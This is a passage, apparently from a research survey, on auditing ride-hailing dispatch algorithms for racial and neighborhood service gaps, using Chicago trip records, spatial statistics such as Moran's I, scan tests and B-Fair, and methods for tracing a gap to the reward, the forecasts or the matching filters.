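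Cobb, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination*, tested this idea with a simulation of ride-hailing in Chicago. Nock and colleagues describe a preliminary version. Each recorded trip became a simulated customer, whose race the model assigned at random according to the racial makeup of the neighborhood where the rider probably lived. Simulated drivers moved around the real street network, and some refused Black customers. The software offered a refused customer to another driver eight seconds later.

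The researchers raised the share of biased drivers until the simulation matched the cancellation rates from the field experiments. In the final version, the rates matched when just over 3% of drivers were biased. The true share is higher if more drivers discriminate but do so only some of the time. Rematching customers and prioritizing those who had waited a long time kept the average effect on waits below one minute, about a tenth of the effect with traditional taxis.

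Cobb and colleagues then found that, without any driver discrimination, Black riders still waited about 50% longer than White riders because of where people live. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination* explains that many Black Chicagoans live on the South Side, farther from the busy areas around downtown where drivers gather. The researchers estimate that closing the gap would save Black riders time worth $4.2 million to $7 million a year.

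This is the most relevant result here for service redlining, but it comes from a model. The gap was 15% or less in the preliminary version, so its size evidently depends on how the researchers model drivers and riders. In that version, drivers started at random intersections, although real drivers start from home. Its matching rule was a simple handwritten one that weighed distance, waiting time and driver revenue, so a large racial gap can appear without a learned policy.

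### Fares in Chicago's trip records

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and publishes the records. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with about 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019 and kept about 68 million after removing shared rides and incomplete records. They calculated the average fare per mile for each census tract and compared it with the tract's demographics.

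The researchers measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. They split the tracts into two groups at many different thresholds, such as 20% non-White, and combined the results into a weighted average. For trips ending in a tract, the combined effect for the non-White share was −0.32. The negative sign means that tracts with fewer non-White residents had lower fares. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect was −0.28 for poverty and 0.69 for the share of residents over 40, so age was more strongly associated with fares than race was. Taxi fares showed no significant association with race.

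Slow traffic is one possible explanation, since fares depend on time as well as distance. Trips to tracts with more non-White residents also took longer per mile, with an effect of −0.31, almost the same size as the one for fares. But taxi meters usually charge for time in traffic too, so slow streets alone should have raised taxi fares in the same places. The taxi data are a weak check, though, because they cover fewer tracts and, before cleaning, included a fare of about $90,000 a mile.

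Pandey and Caliskan suspect a shortage of drivers. Across the city, tracts with more trips had higher fares, as expected with surge pricing. Tracts with more non-White residents had fewer trips but still had higher fares, which would make sense if cars were even scarcer there than riders. The records can't confirm this because they don't include ride requests or the positions of empty cars.

In Block Club Chicago's *Uber, Lyft Charges More for Riders Going to Chicago's Non-White Neighborhoods* (2020), the companies objected to the analysis. Lyft called it "deeply flawed," and one statement listed land use, trip purpose and time of day as factors the researchers might have missed. The point about time of day is fair, since a tract whose residents mostly travel at rush hour will have higher average fares. The researchers agreed that their findings gave no direct evidence of causes.

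The city also rounds fares to the nearest $2.50 to protect riders' privacy. A fare of $6.20 becomes $5 and a fare of $6.30 becomes $7.50. The rounding errors mostly cancel out over millions of trips, but they make comparisons of a few short trips unreliable.

### What completed trips leave out

A trip appears in Chicago's records only if a driver accepted it and the rider agreed to the price. This can distort average fares as well as trip counts. Suppose that in each of two areas, the app offers ten people a trip for $10 and another ten people the same trip for $20 during a surge. In the first area, people have other ways to travel, so eight accept the lower price and two accept the higher one. The average recorded fare is (8 × 10 + 2 × 20)/10 = $12. In the second area, there is no good alternative and everyone accepts, so the average is $15. The second area's average recorded fare is 25%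 higher, although the app quoted the same prices in both areas.

That gap would help show who pays for surges, but it wouldn't establish that the software charges one area more. Riders' dependence on the service can also affect prices. Leccese (2022), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Congestion Taxes?*, argues that companies can pass more of a tax on to riders in minority areas if those riders respond differently to higher prices.

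Lyft gave Brown records of 6.3 million trips from Los Angeles County in late 2016, with an anonymous number for each rider. She found that Lyft served census tracts with 99.8% of the county's population. After adjusting for neighborhood characteristics, she found no sign of less service in low-income or majority-Black areas. Riders in those areas took more trips each, while riders in majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic areas took fewer.

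Because trips per rider leave out people who never joined, Brown recommends in Transfers Magazine that cities also track users per resident. Riders took about 7% more trips for each 10% increase in the share of households without a car, so a high number of trips may reflect greater need rather than good service.

### Trips into a neighborhood

Most of these audits focused on where a trip starts. But the first riders hurt by a learned dispatch policy may be those going to a low-value area. These riders may be downtown, where quoted waits are short, so a grid of pickup points would not detect the harm. The Seattle test would not detect it either, because the students entered their destinations only after the car had arrived.

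Drivers have a similar incentive. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chicago drivers in central and airport areas earned substantially more than those in outlying areas between 2018 and 2023. The city's records don't link trips to drivers, so the researchers used an algorithm to reconstruct plausible working days. Drivers can act on such differences more easily now that they usually see a trip's destination before accepting it.

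Trip records include destinations, and in Chicago the association between race and fares was somewhat stronger for trips ending in a tract (−0.32) than for those starting there (−0.22), though this could have many causes. A direct test of the destination's effect would send the same riders to the same downtown corner, assign their destinations at random, and have them enter the address before requesting the car. Ge and colleagues calculated that it takes about 400 trips to detect a 10% difference in actual waits and about 1,700 to detect a 5% difference.

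## Testing whether a geographic pattern is more than chance

Some neighborhoods will have the worst service even in a fair system, because waits and cancellations vary by chance. An auditor needs to know whether the worst areas are worse than chance alone would explain. The usual tool is a significance test, which gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the system were fair. Auditors often call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. With geographic data, the standard calculation can give a p-value that is far too small.

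### Neighboring areas are not separate evidence

Most significance tests assume that observations are independent, but neighboring areas share roads, weather and passing drivers, and a shortage in one soon reaches the next. This is called spatial dependence. Suppose an audit compares 100 census tracts that form ten groups of ten, and waits within each group rise and fall together. The audit then has only about ten independent observations, and its true margin of error is √10, or about 3.2, times what the standard formula gives. The Washington regressions may also understate their margins of error for this reason.

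Moran's I is a common measure of spatial dependence:

I = (n/W) × Σ wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here n is the number of areas, yᵢ is the wait in area i and ȳ is the average wait. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if areas i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. For four areas in a row with waits of 4, 4, 8 and 8 minutes, I is 0.33. If the same waits alternate (4, 8, 4, 8), I is −1. If waits in neighboring areas are unrelated, I is close to zero on a large map.

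Spatial dependence distorts an audit most when service and demographics both cluster. Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2021), in *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, use an example with 16 map tiles, half of them "high" on a measure such as income and half "low". A planner gives six tiles a service, and an auditor reports bias if one type of tile is more than 1.2 times as likely as the other to get it. If the planner picks tiles at random, the auditor reports bias 61% of the time, so the fixed ratio is a poor test for such small numbers even without clustering. If the service needs a connected two-by-three block and the planner picks one without looking at income, every possible block has four tiles of one type and two of the other. The ratio is then always 2, so the auditor always reports bias.

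One remedy is to estimate the broad spatial pattern in both service and demographics and remove it before comparing the two. In simulations where service and demographics each clustered geographically but were unrelated to each other, the ordinary test found an association too often, while the adjusted test found one less than 5% of the time.

The adjustment can also hide a real problem. Majumdar and colleagues mapped Chicago's bike-share stations, and their map looks almost like the reverse of a map of where the city's Black residents live. If an operator's choices followed segregation, the spatial pattern is the evidence, and an adjustment that removes it would clear the operator.

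### Many areas and movable boundaries

An auditor who tests 100 independent areas at the 5% level should expect five false alarms in a fair city, and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% here. This is too strict when the areas overlap, because the tests share much of their data.

The answer also depends on where the auditor draws the lines. Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, warn that someone could draw boundaries on purpose to hide discrimination. Sacharidis and colleagues' slides illustrate this with a small grid of outcomes, and the same thing can happen with ride requests. Suppose each quarter of a city has 100 requests, and this many find no car:

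| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 70 | 10 |
| South | 70 | 10 |

Suppose 70% of requests fail in the western half of a city and 10% in the eastern half. An auditor who compares north with south instead could find that 40% fail in each half and miss the gap. Geographers call this dependence on boundaries the modifiable areal unit problem. It can arise without bad intent, since ZIP codes and census tracts are also just one way of dividing a city.

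Dividing a region into smaller areas doesn't reliably expose a local cluster of bad outcomes. In *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) give an example with a small cluster where 90% of people get a bad outcome, compared with 54% overall. The cluster is visible when the region is divided into four vertical strips, but not when it is divided into two large cells or four horizontal strips.

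An earlier method averaged the variation between areas over many different grids. Sacharidis and colleagues tested it on two artificial maps with 10,000 outcomes each. One was fair, and in the other, people in the western half were twice as likely to get a good outcome. The fair map got the worse score, 0.0522 against 0.0431, because its people were unevenly spread, so some cells were nearly empty and had extreme rates by chance.

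### The spatial scan test

Sacharidis and colleagues instead adapted the spatial scan test, which epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. For ride requests, it works like this:

1. List candidate regions of many sizes and positions, which may overlap.
2. For each region, calculate how much better two service rates, one inside and one outside, explain the data than a single rate for the whole city.
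3. Keep the region with the largest improvement.
4. Simulate a fair city. Leave every request where it was, but decide at random whether it succeeds, using the citywide rate. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the simulated map.
5. Do this many times and rank the real city's result among the simulated ones. If it ranks k-th out of w maps, counting the real one, the p-value is k/w.

Step 2 uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes under a given explanation. For a group of b requests of which a succeed, the highest possible log-likelihood is

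ℓ(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (b − a) ln(1 − a/b)

Suppose drivers serve 120 of 200 requests in one region (60%) and 1,530 of 1,800 elsewhere (85%). Citywide, they serve 1,650 of 2,000, or 82.5%.

- Inside: 120 ln 0.6 + 80 ln 0.4 = −134.6
- Outside: 1,530 ln 0.85 + 270 ln 0.15 = −760.9
- One rate for the city: 1,650 ln 0.825 + 350 ln 0.175 = −927.5

The log-likelihood ratio is −134.6 − 760.9 + 927.5 = 32.0. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the ratio can never be negative, and a positive value alone is not evidence of a real pattern. The auditor has to compare 32.0 with the largest ratio anywhere on each simulated map. If none of 999 simulated maps reaches 32.0, the p-value is 1/1,000.

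In one of Sacharidis and colleagues' tests, ratios above 9.6 were significant at the 0.5% level. The usual threshold at that level is about 3.9 for a single region chosen in advance. Theirs was higher to account for searching thousands of places. An auditor can't reuse the 9.6, because the threshold depends on the number of requests and on the candidate regions. However, a ratio of 32 would almost certainly be significant in any city where requests succeed or fail independently.

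That test covered 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America in 2021, of which the bank approved 62%. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, 59 cells were significant. When the researchers scanned 2,000 overlapping squares instead, 700 were significant, and they narrowed these to 28 that didn't overlap. They also tested a model they had trained to recognize serious crimes in Los Angeles. The model recognized 58% of these crimes overall but only 51% in part of Hollywood.

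The strongest mortgage result was a region of northern California where the bank approved 84% of nearly 8,000 applications, an unusually high rate. The scan detects differences in either direction, so an auditor looking for underservice has to check whether each area it finds did unusually well or unusually badly.

The scan also uses only locations and outcomes. In the example, the region with 60% service could be a poor Black neighborhood, a wealthy suburb or the streets around a stadium, and the ratio would be 32 in each case. The auditor cannot tell from the ratio whether a dispatch policy or a closed bridge caused the gap. To assess service redlining, the auditor would have to look up who lives in the region and check whether the gap persists. Lettich and colleagues describe a 2025 extension by Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi that compares pairs of areas that differ in a protected attribute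 but are otherwise alike.

In one sentence, the paper reverses the test's verdict. It calls a system fair when the p-value is below the threshold, but a low p-value is evidence against fairness.

### When the simulated cities are too uniform

Step 4 assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently. In practice, failures cluster, for instance when a concert empties the surrounding streets of cars. Suppose requests in the example come in groups of ten that either all succeed or all fail. The region then has 12 successes in 20 independent groups, and the rest of the city has 153 in 180. The success rates are unchanged, but the log-likelihood ratio falls from 32 to 3.2, which would be unremarkable after a search of thousands of regions.

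Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, proved that ignoring spatial dependence produces too many false alarms under certain conditions. They proposed simulating maps in which neighboring areas resemble each other as much as they do in the real data outside any clusters. With this change, a brain cancer cluster in New Mexico that had looked highly significant no longer was. In French chickenpox records, the standard test had found a hot spot in almost every period. *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic* (2019) also reports that the standard test's false-alarm rate rises sharply with spatial dependence, and that the clusters it finds tend to be slightly misplaced.

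This correction helps account for chance, but an auditor still has to decide which clustering is legitimate, and the protocol from Jafta and colleagues makes that decision explicit. They object that if a test treats fairness as the absence of spatial variation, it measures how strongly outcomes cluster, whatever the reason.

### The six-step protocol

The protocol applies to yes-or-no decisions about individuals, such as whether a lender refuses a loan. An auditor could also apply it to whether a ride request gets a car.

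**1. The regulator declares who is comparable.** With experts and affected people, it lists the features that can justify a different outcome. In a dispatch audit, these might include the time of the request and the type of vehicle. The auditor then removes the part of each feature that location explains, so that living in a favored area doesn't count as merit.

**2. Declare the fair world.** The regulator decides how much outcomes may vary across the map in a fair system.

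**3. The auditor fits the background models without the outcomes.** These models estimate the probability that a resident of each place belongs to the protected group, and the location effects from step 1. Leaving out the outcomes keeps them from influencing who counts as comparable.

**4. Compute the disparity.** Jafta and colleagues use a measure called B-Fair, which compares pairs of similar people. A pair counts only if the two people have different outcomes and the one in the area with more protected residents has the worse one. The score is

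T = Σ wᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Δᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

where πᵢ is the protected group's estimated share at person i's location, wᵢⱼ is higher for more similar pairs, and Δᵢⱼ is 1 for pairs that count and 0 for all others. Take three equally similar pairs. In the first, a rider in an 80% Black area gets no car and one in a 30% Black area does, which adds 0.5. In the second, the rider in the less Black area is the one without a car, and in the third both riders get one, so neither pair adds anything. The score is 0.5/3 = 0.17. The auditor recalculates it for many plausible versions of the background models and uses a value near the low end, so that a shaky estimate doesn't trigger an alarm.

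Even a fair system scores above zero, because some gaps arise by chance. If two similar riders each have an independent 50% chance of getting a car, there is a 25% chance that only the one in the more protected area misses out. The auditor therefore fits the declared model of a fair system to the city's data, uses it to generate hundreds of sets of outcomes, and checks how often they score as high as the real outcomes.

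The report gives the verdict, the declarations, the score and its uncertainty, the range of scores a fair system would get in that city, and the limits of the conclusion.

A positive finding means that outcomes are worse where more of the protected group lives, compared with the declared fair world, but it doesn't establish why. B-Fair also misses unfair treatment of areas unrelated to the protected group, which a scan could find.

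### How much variation to permit

In step 2, the regulator sets a number, r. The auditor places an r × r grid of points over the city and lets the fair world's outcomes vary smoothly around them. In a city 20 km across, r = 2 puts points only at the corners, which permits broad trends such as slower service toward one side. With r = 5, the points are 5 km apart, so whole districts can have worse service without it counting as unfair.

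Jafta and colleagues tested several values on simulated cities where outcomes clustered for legitimate reasons. In these tests, the auditor knew each place's true demographics and each person's true merit.

| r | Distance between points in a 20 km city | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 km | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 10 km | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 6.7 km | 3.0% | 30.0% |
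| 5 | 5 km | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 6 | 4 km | 0.6% | 11.0% |

With a low r, the audit flags legitimate clustering as unfair, and with a high r, it misses most real unfairness. The data can't show which r is right, because legitimate and unfair regional patterns can look identical. Like the other definitions, r should be fixed in advance, and the regulator should also publish the verdicts for neighboring values.

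### False alarms and missed gaps

The main simulations used r = 3 and cities of 800 people. The unfair systems were moderately unfair. A person with a 50% chance of a bad outcome in an area where 20% of residents belong to the protected group would have about a 59% chance in an area where 50% do.

| Audit | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No legitimate clustering allowed, true demographics known | 15.9% | 64.6% |
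| Borrowed threshold, true demographics known | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Borrowed threshold, demographics estimated | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Local calibration, true demographics known | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Local calibration, demographics estimated | 3.4% | 22.4% |

The borrowed threshold came from simulated cities without clustering, where it flagged 5% of fair systems. It fails elsewhere because two smooth patterns, such as traffic and race, can correlate by chance, and the strength of that correlation varies from city to city. Jafta and colleagues give two examples. A fair system in one city scored 0.0468, below the threshold calibrated for that city (0.0508) but above the borrowed one (0.0441), which therefore wrongly flagged it. An unfair system in another city scored 0.0405, above that city's threshold (0.0396) but below the borrowed one, which therefore missed it. The researchers chose these cities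 to illustrate the point, and locally calibrated thresholds also miss most unfair systems.

An auditor in practice has to estimate the demographics, so the last row is the realistic one. Suppose half of all systems are unfair in the way simulated here. Of 100 systems, the audit would flag 11 of the 50 unfair ones and about two of the 50 fair ones, so a flag would be right about 87% of the time. Of the 87 systems with a clean result, 39 would be unfair. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of unfairness only from 50% to 45%, and an operator that presents it as proof of fairness greatly overstates the result.

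More data should make a gap of a given size easier to find, but it can also increase false alarms. When the simulated cities grew from 400 to 1,600 people, the share of fair systems flagged by an audit with r = 3 rose from 5.0% to 10.2%, even with the true demographics. This happens because no smooth surface matches legitimate variation exactly, and a large enough sample makes the mismatch detectable. In ride-hailing, an inside audit may cover millions of requests, so almost any difference will be statistically significant. The auditor should pay more attention to the size of the gap than to the p-value.

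### Where people spend their day

All of these methods assign each person to one place, usually their home. A hospital cleaner might live in one neighborhood, pray in another and request most rides from the hospital at midnight. If the service fails people with that routine, an audit by home address may show the failures scattered across the city and miss the pattern.

Lettich and colleagues extend the scan test to such routines. They divide a city into cells and link each person to the eight cells where that person stops on the most days. The scan then compares people who share a combination of cells, adjacent or not, with everyone else. To reduce the boundary problem, the researchers repeat this with 40 grids, with cells from 50 meters to a kilometer across.

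Researchers tested the method on 100,000 simulated residents of Atlanta over ten days. In each test, they lowered the rate of good outcomes for about 400 people who had all stopped in the same two places.

| Gap in good outcomes | Tests in which the scan found a gap | Affected people it identified | Identified people who were really affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 45.1% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
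| 30 points | 94.2% | 81.6% | 35.2% |
| 40 points | 99.8% | 92.6% | 19.3% |
| 50 points | 100% | 97.5% | 11.7% |
| 60 points | 100% | 99.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns cover only the tests in which the scan found a gap. Larger gaps are easier to detect but harder to locate precisely, because cells that only overlap the affected places also become significant. With a gap of 40 points, four out of five people the scan identified had been treated like everyone else. Lettich and colleagues recommend first using all the grids to check for a gap, then using the finer ones to narrow down its location.

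The method requires a record of where people go all day. A ride-hailing company has records only of the trips people take with it, and asking for more would seriously intrude on their privacy. For most service audits, comparing trips by both origin and destination is probably a better first step.

### From other decisions to dispatch

None of these studies tested dispatch records. Sacharidis and colleagues used mortgage and crime data, and the evidence for both the six-step protocol and the activity-space scan comes from simulations. The bike-share example is the closest to a coverage policy because it concerns where an operator offers a service.

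B-Fair has been tested on real data once, in Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues' *B-Fair* (2026), which examined car insurance premiums in Chicago ZIP codes. The basic score fell just short of the threshold, with a p-value of 0.068. The researchers then allowed for uncertainty in the background models and concluded that the disparity was real, because all 500 versions of the score were above the threshold. The first result seems more reliable, since the 500 versions all use the same premiums and so can't show how often chance would produce such a pattern. The analysis also predates the local calibration in the protocol.

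Two studies of transport come closer but don't test a real service for fairness. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Ridesourcing and Taxi Demand by Taxi zones* (2020) calculated Moran's I for ride-hailing and taxi use in New York, before and after accounting for demographics and land use. Use reflects both demand for the services and their availability. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulated fleets of driverless cars in three cities and measured how much slower trips were than their length would predict. The delays clustered in neighboring zones under all three methods of coordinating the cars, and the disparity grew with demand. It was consistently larger when the researchers grouped trips by origin than by destination.

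An inside auditor could run the scan test on a company's logs today, because the test requires only the location of each request and whether it succeeded. Chicago's public records contain no failed requests, so an outside auditor would have to scan something else, such as fares, with a version of the test for continuous values. Neither scan could detect censored demand, because it produces no requests or fares.

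## Finding which part of the system causes the gap

Suppose riders in area B, a mostly Black neighborhood, wait longer than chance can explain, and the company has given the auditor its logs, code and simulator. At least seven things could cause the gap. The auditor can test each by changing or checking one part of the system and leaving the rest alone.

| Possible cause | Test | Access needed | Result that would rule it out |
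|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Change what the policy maximizes | Training code, simulator | The gap stays the same |
| Demand forecast | Replace a forecast based on completed trips with one based on app openings | Forecasting model, app logs | The gap stays the same |
| Value function | Compare each area's value with what drivers went on to earn there | Value estimates, driver earnings | The estimates are as accurate for B as for other areas |
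| Matching filters | Count the pairings each filter discards, then loosen it in a replay | Matching code, discarded pairings | The gap stays the same |
| Manual exclusions | Search the settings and their change history for lists of places | Configuration files, staff records | No setting singles out B |
| Driver choices | Compare how often drivers accept similar offers in different areas | Offer logs | Drivers accept offers involving B as often as others |
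| Road distance | Compare pickup times for cars at the same straight-line distance | Road map, car positions | Pickups in B take no longer than elsewhere |

Searching the settings takes the least work, so it should come first. Retraining a model would not have revealed Amazon's decision to exclude two Washington ZIP codes. The filters should come next, because a pairing that a filter discards never gets a score, whatever the reward.

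Testing one part at a time can miss the causes of a gap when each is enough to produce it alone. Suppose a manual rule keeps cars out of B after 10 pm, and the value function assigns B such a low value that the software wouldn't send cars there anyway. Removing only one leaves the gap in place, so an auditor who tests them separately would wrongly rule out both. The auditor should therefore also change suspected parts in pairs.

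*RideSkill* (2026), a simulation of shared rides, shows how the effects of different parts of a system can overlap. A stronger fairness setting made results more equal between vehicles when idle cars stayed where they were. The setting had less effect when the software also moved idle cars to busy areas, because those cars typically had lower incomes and the move already helped them. These results concern fairness between vehicles, and moving idle cars to busy areas could still make service worse in quiet ones.

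### Replaying a day of requests

Several of the tests rely on replay, which means running recorded requests through an altered version of the policy:

1. Load a day's requests and the drivers' positions at the start of the day.
2. Run the current policy in the simulator and check that it reproduces the gap in the logs.
3. Change one part, such as a filter.
4. Run the same requests again.
5. Compare waits and unfilled requests by neighborhood, then repeat with other days.

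If auditors skip step 2, they may not notice that the simulator is missing most of what produces the gap. For example, if riders in B really waited four minutes longer but the simulator shows a difference of one minute, any result from step 3 would apply only to that one minute.

A quicker version is to take a single logged batch of riders and drivers, recalculate the scores and check which matches would have been chosen. This needs no assumptions about how people behave, but it works for only one batch at a time, because the first changed match leaves a driver somewhere else and the logged positions are wrong from then on.

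### Where replay fails

A full replay requires guessing how people would have reacted, because the logs don't cover offers that drivers never received or requests that riders never made.

The simulator in *ARMA-Design* (2024), which studies how to schedule policy experiments, deals with part of this problem. It divides a real city into 85 hexagonal regions and matches orders every two seconds. A model trained on past data predicts whether each driver will reject an order. Idle drivers go offline and new drivers appear according to historical patterns, so a policy that made B more profitable would attract no extra drivers in the simulator.

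Real drivers do change their hours. In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers a minimum share of what riders pay. The business school NYU Stern reports that the affected drivers then drove 8.6% to 33.3% more hours a week for Lyft. A replay with fixed hours would have missed this increase.

A successful change can look like a failure if it leads riders to request more trips. Suppose people in B make 100 requests in an evening and 60 get a car. In the replay, an altered policy fills 80 of the same 100 requests. When the company tries the policy in service, people hear that cars are easier to get, and requests rise to 130. If the policy still provides 80 trips, it fills only 62% of requests, barely more than the original 60%, even though it provides 20 more trips. The auditor should therefore count trips per resident as well as the share of requests filled.

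### Checking the value map

To find out whether the value function underrates B, the auditor first needs the function's estimates by neighborhood and hour. Companies can produce these. For example, Azagirre and colleagues plotted Lyft's estimates for one San Francisco neighborhood over 14 days. They were lowest late at night and in the early morning and typically peaked on weekends, so the auditor should compare neighborhoods at the same hour of the week.

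A low value may be accurate. In the earlier two-area example, the value function rated being in A at $20 for a driver and being in B at $12, so a trip to B had to pay $7.60 more than a trip to A for the system to choose it. The auditor can compare those values with what drivers earned after dropping someone off in each area. If drivers earned about $20 and $12, the value function is accurate and the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the reward. If drivers in B earned $17, the function underrates B by $5. With the correct value, the extra fare needed would be 0.95 × (20 − 17) = $2.85.

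This comparison can mislead if the drivers who go to B are unusual. Some may live there and log off after the trip, which would make B look less profitable than it is for a driver who keeps working. The auditor can reduce the problem by comparing drivers who stayed online for similar lengths of time.

An auditor may also have to work without the company's estimates. The lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs. They also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, since the platform presumably considered them about equally risky. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, which suggests that the platform's score underestimated Black borrowers' risk. A dispatch auditor could similarly check whether, among trips with the same score, drivers did better after trips to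 B.

Errors in the map can also directly affect where drivers go. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues point out that DiDi's value map can be used to advise drivers on hot and cold areas at different times of day. An underrated area could then lose cars both through the matching and because drivers are advised to go elsewhere.

### Swapping the demand forecast

If a company positions empty cars using a demand forecast based on completed trips, it can send too few to areas where riders have given up requesting them. Auditors can test for this by building a second forecast from app openings, including those that end without a request, and running the same rebalancing software with each. If the gap shrinks with the second forecast, the first was contributing to it. If the gap doesn't change, the forecast could still be a cause, because both forecasts miss people who no longer open the app.

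Guo and colleagues' results show how to separate a forecast from the objective that uses it, although they didn't run this exact swap. They simulated one day, June 26, 2019, with 2,000 cars in Manhattan's 63 taxi zones. They tried many forecasts, each with and without fairness weights, which gave slightly more priority to riders in outlying, poorer and less White zones. The table gives the standard deviation of waiting times across zones, in seconds.

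| Forecast | Without fairness weights | With fairness weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.80 | 22.52 |
| Demographic data added, errors penalized | 21.84 | 21.06 |

The new forecast alone reduced the variation by 0.96 seconds, and the weights alone reduced it by 0.28. Together they reduced it by 1.74 seconds, or 7.6%, more than the sum of their separate effects. The 6.48% improvement that Guo and colleagues report compares the two figures in the right-hand column, so it measures only the effect of changing the forecast.

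Forecast errors explain little of the gap. When the researchers gave the software the day's actual demand, without the weights, the variation fell by only a quarter of a second, to 22.55 seconds. The new forecast did better, but without correcting the original cause. Its training penalized overestimates, so it tended to underestimate demand, and the software sent fewer cars on unnecessary trips.

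The "actual" demand also came from trip records, so the experiment can't show how much demand was censored. The differences are only about a second in an average wait of 90 seconds, and they come from one simulated day. But the effect of the weights looks consistent, since they reduced the variation with 16 of the 17 forecasts.

### Alternating policies over time

With a live experiment, auditors don't have to guess how drivers and riders will react. But if only half of the riders get the new policy, both halves still share the same drivers. If the new policy spreads cars better across the city, riders under the old one benefit too, and comparing the two halves misses part of the effect.

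Lyft therefore switched each entire region back and forth between the two policies. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, the first hour gets one policy at random and the next hour gets the other. The assignments are reversed the following week, so each hour of the week runs under both policies. Analysts discard the data from just before and after each switch.

Lyft's measurements took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so the company needed blocks longer than four hours. The policy could move drivers only by matching them with riders going the right way. An area that few riders travel to would presumably take longer to improve, or the company might need to send empty cars there.

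An auditor can use the same experiment but compare results by neighborhood, which takes more time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 80% to 85% of requests filled, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 900 requests under each policy. Suppose B produces 30 requests in a six-hour block and the auditor discards the first three hours, leaving about 15. Each policy then needs 60 blocks, so the experiment takes 30 days. It would take longer in practice because requests in the same block tend to succeed or fail together.

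Short blocks also can't detect slow changes. Someone who deleted the app last year won't notice that service in B is better in alternating six-hour blocks. To measure whether such people return, the company would have to run the new policy for months in some districts and compare them with similar districts without it.

### The marginal reward test

A company may answer that its policy sends cars where they earn most. The auditor can test this by estimating how much reward one more car would add in B and how much would be lost by taking it from another area. If the gain exceeds the loss, moving the car would increase the total reward, so reward maximization can't explain the gap.

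The idea comes from a test of lending that the economist Gary Becker first described and that Coots and colleagues used in their audit. If a lender prices loans accurately, they should be about equally profitable for every group. Higher profits on one group's loans suggest that the lender charges that group too much for its risk. The corresponding figures for dispatch might look like this:

| | Area A | Area B |
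|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10 | 4 |
| Total earnings per hour | $300 | $100 |
| Average per car | $30 | $25 |
| Lost by removing one car | $14 | $22 |
| Gained by adding one car | $12 | $20 |

Moving one car from A to B would lose $14 and gain $20, so total earnings would rise by $6 an hour, even though the higher average in A, by $5 a car, seems to support the company. A policy that maximized earnings would have moved the car, unless the drive cost more than the gain. If a fifth car in B would add only $8, the company's explanation would hold, although the gap might still be unfair.

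Average earnings can also overstate what another car would earn. Four cars in B might average $40 an hour because they have regular airport trips, while a fifth would find almost no work. An auditor who looked only at the average would wrongly accuse the company of forgoing revenue by not sending more cars there.

Coots and colleagues could compare average profits because the lender set a price for each loan. They explain why average default rates would have been misleading. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. One group's borrowers have risks of 2% and 4%, and another's have risks of 6% and 8%. The second group will default more than twice as often, though the lender applied the same rule to both. Comparing average results for cars is more like comparing default rates, because the dispatcher sets no price that would make every car equally profitable.

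An extra car's own earnings are also the wrong figure, because it may take trips from other cars. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (Raman, Shah and Dickerson, 2021) gives an example with three drivers and two requests, worth $10 and $5. The first and second drivers can reach the $10 rider, and the second and third can reach the $5 rider. Any two drivers can collect the full $15, so adding the remaining driver brings in nothing more, even if that driver gets the $10 trip. The auditor therefore has to compare earnings across the whole city with and without the extra car, either in the simulator or by paying randomly chosen idle drivers to wait in B on randomly chosen evenings.

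The test has to use the reward the policy was trained on, including future earnings and any penalties. Coots and colleagues faced a similar complication because the lender they studied wanted higher returns from riskier borrowers. They found that its target returns for Black borrowers were among the highest, so this preference couldn't explain the lower profits on loans to those borrowers.

If the extra car would earn more in B, the auditor still has to find out why the policy didn't send it. The value function may be wrong, a filter may be blocking the car, or drivers may refuse to go. If the extra car earns little, the result may reflect censored demand, because one evening of better service won't bring back riders who have given up. The auditor should repeat the test after several weeks of better service before accepting the company's explanation.

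### Changing the reward

An auditor can test whether the reward contributes to the gap by retraining the policy with a different reward while keeping the data, fleet and roads the same. Training is partly random, so each version needs several runs. If the gap consistently differs between the two versions, the change in reward caused the difference.

Auditors can learn more about the cause of a gap by removing part of the objective than by adding to it. In the two-area example, removing the value term would send the driver to B, where the fare is higher, so that term caused the choice. Adding a bonus for trips to B could also send the driver there, but a large enough bonus would do that whatever the cause. Most published experiments add a fairness term, so they are better evidence about remedies than about causes.

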